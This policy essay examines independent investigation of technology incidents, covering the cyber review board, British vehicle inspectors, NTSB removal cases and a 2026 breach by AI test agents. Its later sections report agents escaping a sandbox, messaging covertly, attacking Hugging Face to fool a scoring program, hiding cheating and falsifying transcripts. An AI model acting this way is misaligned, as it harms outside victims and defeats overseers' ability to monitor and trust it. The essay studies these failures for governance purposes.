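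The executive order is partly to blame. Its only criterion for review was that an incident be "significant", as other government documents defined the term. Some of the people behind the order admitted in Lawfare that "we should have provided much clearer standards". Vague criteria make it easy to avoid an embarrassing case, because nobody has to explain the choice.

The members' commercial interests were another problem. Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, and Adkins withdrew from the Microsoft review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who took over as acting deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but no longer worked there. A company may hesitate to show its weaknesses to a competitor's employees, and members may go easy on their own customers. Industry experts have no vote on the cause under the NTSB's party system, but they had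 seats on the cyber board.

Defenders could point to the Microsoft review, in which a board with industry members and no subpoena power strongly criticized one of the government's largest suppliers, and the supplier accepted the criticism. Herr, who testified before that report appeared, also argued that nobody else was in a position to do this work, because security firms have to keep their clients happy, hacked companies worry about lawsuits, and prosecutors are trying to prove a case.

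The Microsoft review is good evidence that a voluntary inquiry can produce a candid report, but weaker evidence that subpoenas are unnecessary. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, and refusing to cooperate would have put those sales at risk. Refusing also would not have kept the intrusion secret, because a federal agency had discovered it in its own logs. A company that had no government contracts and held the only records could more easily have refused.

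### The end of the cyber board

In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of several DHS advisory committees, including everyone on the board. SecurityWeek reported that Huffman wrote in a memo that the reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources".

The board had recently begun to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies and collected call records. It never finished the review, and no one else was required to. A bill introduced in November 2026 would create a new board for both AI and cyber incidents.

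### Britain's inspectors

Britain gave its investigators a statutory basis from the start. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. An inspector investigates what caused an incident but may not determine blame or liability, although a report may include findings from which readers could infer them. The Act also covers near misses that could have injured someone or damaged property.

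The inspectors have far broader powers than the cyber board had. They can require anyone to provide information and to leave evidence untouched. They can search premises, operate the computers there, and seize material if copying it would not be enough. They need a warrant to search, unless waiting for one would undermine the investigation. Anyone who obstructs them or knowingly gives them false information can face two years in prison. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one suspected of a crime.

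The Act also protects the information inspectors collect. An inspector who discloses it without legal authority, or uses it for another purpose, commits an offense that carries up to two years in prison. The same applies to anyone who receives the information from an inspector, other than through publication. This should reassure a company that has to hand over its source code. But the Act leaves it to regulations to settle whether the information could be used against the company in court, a question US law already settles for NTSB reports. Companies therefore cannot yet know how candid they can safely be.

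Regulations will also determine whether the inspectors' reports become public. Under the Act, inspectors must report their findings to the minister and may publish information about their investigations, but the minister can limit how they do so. They are civil servants whose terms the minister sets. Because the minister is responsible for authorizing the vehicles too, an inspector might have to criticize the minister's own decision. The arrangement may work better in practice than these rules suggest, since Britain's air, rail and marine investigators also belong to the transport department and have a good reputation for independence.

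The inspectors can investigate only incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. Vehicles with partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, would not qualify, so the inspectors could not investigate a British crash like the ones in San Antonio and Philadelphia unless an authorized vehicle was also involved.

At the end of 2026 the inspectors probably still have no powers. Their part of the Act takes effect only when the minister issues regulations to start it. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* describes regulations that started a different part, on permits for automated passenger services, on May 15, 2026. The government was still gathering evidence for more detailed rules in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a 2025 consultation document, and the law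 firm SHMA quotes an official plan to implement the Act in 2027. Britain can now issue permits for driverless taxi services, but it seems that no one yet has the job of investigating their accidents under the Act.

### Whether a statute protects investigators

The cyber board might have survived if Congress had established it by law, though a statute did not protect Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the NTSB. On May 5, 2025, the White House sent Brown a short email ending his board membership immediately. The law allows a president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the email gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown sued, and Fortune (2025) reported that he later added a claim of racial discrimination, alleging a pattern of removing Black commissioners. The administration replied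 that the restriction on removing members was unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court took up that question in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only explanation she received was that her service did not fit the administration's priorities. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal for such reasons.

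On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court overruled that decision by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. It found that the FTC exercises that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The court had upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day because of the Reserve's distinct history.

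The NTSB seemed to have a better case than the FTC, since it is not a regulator. But the court did not say exactly where executive power ends. It said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". On October 31, 2026, federal district judge Dabney Friedrich applied the ruling to the NTSB, holding that its members wield executive power and that the president can therefore dismiss them at will. Friedrich also rejected the discrimination claim. Brown had filed a second suit to remove the new occupant of the seat, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw* records that the judge dismissed it the same day. A higher court could still disagree about the NTSB.

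If the ruling stands, Congress probably could not give the members of an algorithm board secure terms either. Subpoena power might even weaken their position, because forcing a company to hand over records looks like acting against a private party. A board that could only ask for information would have a stronger claim to independence but, like the cyber board, would depend on companies' goodwill. A pending case may show how far the president's power to dismiss board members extends. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) discusses Trump's dismissal of two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews and advises on counterterrorism programs but does not regulate companies.

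A statute still provides some protection. A memo was enough to empty the cyber board, but ending the NTSB would take an act of Congress. The NTSB kept its staff, budget and legal duty to investigate after Brown's dismissal, and it finished the BlueCruise inquiry ten months later.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also use procedural rules, such as requiring a quorum before an agency can act. The NTSB already has a quorum rule. This gives the Senate some influence, because senators can refuse to confirm new members. But it protects an investigating board poorly, because a president who wanted to block a report could dismiss enough members to prevent a vote. A legal deadline for publishing the evidence might work better. It would apply no matter who held the seats, and the court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

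## The 2026 OpenAI breach and the call for an AI investigation board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company, and no public body was responsible for finding out why they did.

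### How the breach came to light

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among those 198.

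The main attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20 and disclosed its part on July 21.

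OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents caused an outage by overloading a shared service, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. When staff rebuilt the service, they also cleared the board, before anyone knew that it might be evidence.

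### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Hugging Face published a technical account on July 29 and reported the attack to law enforcement. The only outsiders known to have examined OpenAI's evidence were those the company had invited. They included the security firm CrowdStrike and three researchers working for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI and the three researchers published separate reports on August 26.

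About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

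The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as early accounts held. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so they gained nothing from the attack. Guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped the agents, because they already had them.

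The investigators had good access for a private inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two first agreed, and questioned nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

But OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed the seven questions with them, including one it had asked them to add. It could also redact anything not already public. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

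The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had investigated and planned its repairs. The inquiry also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The outside investigators could not examine OpenAI's management as the NTSB had examined Uber's after the Tempe crash.

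They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of the technique. Because agents can falsify their own records, their audit trails have to be harder to alter than Shneiderman's comparison to aircraft flight recorders suggests.

The investigators also had far too many records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. A public board would face the same volume of records, but it could at least use another company's model for the analysis.

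### What the rules require

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, the two lawyers doubted that the breach qualified, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

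The August investigation showed that the agents had tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program. California officials nevertheless said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research group GovAI. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to supply little more than a date and a short summary. The definition of a reportable event is somewhat circular, because a company must know how dangerous an event was before it has to report it, and finding that out may require an investigation.

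OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation either.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit, however, is not an investigation of a particular failure. The bill would also require incident reports and create an emergency authority, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. PYMNTS describes another House bill that would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department.

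The executive branch has moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put a senior defense official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published recommended practices, which call for developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause, and which provide channels for reporting near misses. But the practices are voluntary, and a company can follow them without giving outsiders access.

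### Proposals for an investigator

The first demands were for a single inquiry rather than a permanent board. In July a coalition led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to the Trump administration to ask for an independent investigation with help from independent auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. On July 31 dozens of organizations signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which called on Congress to investigate and to consider binding safeguards.

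In a September Guardian article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Later that month Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board would have five members and a technical staff of engineers and forensic experts.

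Kara's brief deals with the rules around an investigation more than with a new agency. It has seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
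6. Try out safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

| Proposal | What would start an inquiry | How investigators would get evidence | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena's Guardian article | Clear triggers, with the inquiry limited to the incident | Power to compel documents and testimony | A public account, with protection for some confidential information |
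| GovAI | A sufficiently serious incident or near miss | Mandatory preservation of specified data | A plan to fix the failure, checks on it, and lessons for other developers |
| Markey's bill | An agent's attack affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, or a near miss | Subpoenas | A review that assigns no fault or liability |

Markey's trigger might not have covered the breach that prompted the bill. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and lawyers could argue about whether it counts as critical infrastructure. The proposed board might still be able to investigate such a breach under its power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. Kara's trigger would fit the breach better, but someone would still have to decide what "sufficiently serious" means. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similarly vague standard and never reviewed SolarWinds. A workable law would probably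 name a few events that always require an inquiry, such as an agent breaking into another organization's systems, and let the board choose among the rest.

Investigators would also need more than the power to compel documents. To learn why an agent acted as it did, they may need to run the model again under changed conditions, and OpenAI's main model was unavailable. Arnold and Llerena want investigators to have the resources and staff to examine the systems themselves, which is closer to what Britain's vehicle inspectors will be able to do. The duty to preserve data also has to apply before anyone recognizes an incident. A duty that began on July 20, when the breach was discovered, would have started two weeks too late to save the first message board.

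The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI, concerned about its intellectual property, limited the public version to 30. A board would face similar disputes over publication and would need its own authority to decide what the public could see.

Kara's proposal for follow-up is the most demanding, and it addresses a weakness of the NTSB, whose recommendations on automated driving have stayed open for years. The proposal would still need an agency that can order changes. The AI Kill Switch Act could provide one for emergencies by letting the Department of Homeland Security order action against AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

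Other bills propose boards with different purposes. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would set up an AI Risk Board to develop tests and good practices, along with a database of incidents that companies report voluntarily. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a single board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Whether it would improve on the old cyber board depends largely on whether it could issue subpoenas.

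Congress had not settled the matter by December. At a House hearing on December 2, subcommittee members indicated that current law might already be adequate (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

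### Would companies still be candid?

A candid report shows regulators and injured parties exactly what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that such reports become more useful in court as they become more useful for preventing accidents. Mandatory reporting could therefore lead companies to submit careful legal prose instead of information.

Experience in other industries supports the concern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It found few systems that served both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system meant for learning from mistakes will receive few reports if the agency that collects them also imposes fines.

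In aviation, these two jobs are separate. The FAA regulates airlines, but it asked NASA to run a confidential system for reporting safety problems. NASA has no power over airlines, and it can promise anonymity and offer some protection from penalties. Companies are also more willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the NTSB has no regulatory power. Markey's board, which could not assign fault, would follow the same principle.

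Two of OpenAI's breaches fit the worry that a company will be slower to disclose a breach when nobody else has noticed it. OpenAI notified Hugging Face about a day after linking itself to the attack, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. OpenAI's agents had also breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June. The company learned of this in August, and Australia's prime minister said that it gave notice only on September 10, by writing to a general government inbox. The delay may have had other causes, and two cases cannot establish a pattern.

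Kara's safe harbor would spare companies some penalties if they report promptly, but it should not cancel what they owe their victims. Under a rule like the one for NTSB reports, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI using other evidence.

Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A legal duty for every company to report could reduce this disadvantage.

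### A public board or private auditors

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers private standard-setting and audits to an agency that politicians could control. The dismissals at the Cyber Safety Review Board and the NTSB have strengthened his argument. Wei and Heim attribute some of the trust in the NTSB to its insulation from politics, which has weakened. Markey's bill sets five-year terms and limits each party to three members, but under October's court ruling on the NTSB, neither rule would protect a member from dismissal.

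Auditors might also have prevented the breach. OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on this test. When the company later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An auditor comparing a list of tests with a list of monitors could have noticed that this test was not being monitored by the software.

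But a private investigation depends on the company's cooperation, as the METR inquiry shows. The investigators were skilled, took no fee and wrote openly about their limits, yet OpenAI still decided what they could ask. Another company could have refused to let them in.

A law could give private investigators a right of access without relying entirely on a board. It could require a developer to commission an independent inquiry after a serious breach, hand over specified records and publish the result by a deadline. Someone would still have to enforce those duties, and the law would need to stop the developer from choosing a friendly investigator, perhaps by having a public body appoint the investigator instead.

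### Rogue agents or a badly run test

The legal scholar Kate Klonick objects that people misread the breach as a story of rogue AI. Much in OpenAI's own account supports a more ordinary explanation. The company gave capable hacking programs tasks that might be impossible, switched off safeguards, did not monitor the agents' reasoning, and overlooked warnings. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

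The agents' behavior still needs explaining. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized but continued, while others read the same messages and refused to join. Better management might have contained the agents without revealing why some continued and others refused.

Klonick's objection is a good reason to want a broader investigation. Independent researchers examined the agents, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account for much of what happened inside the company. Such a divided inquiry is likely to produce a story about rogue agents, whatever the truth, because outsiders could see the agents but not the rest.

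### What carries over from other industries

Separating investigators from regulators and collecting reports from many kinds of people both seem to carry over well to AI from the industries that Wei and Heim studied. Pesticides can injure farm workers and consumers far from the manufacturer, so doctors, poison control centers and state governments all contribute information about them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, which suggests that an AI board should also take reports from victims and outside researchers instead of relying only on developers.

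Anonymity would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the details of an incident would often identify the company. Confidentiality for individual employees may be more realistic.

Publishing findings would also be difficult. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning, whereas sharing security weaknesses can help attackers. The Hugging Face breach involved both, since the agents used previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also run. The NTSB can usually describe a failed part in its docket without putting other aircraft at risk. A board for AI incidents would sometimes have to withhold technical details until the affected companies had repaired their systems, and it would need a fixed time limit so that the delay did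 not become permanent.
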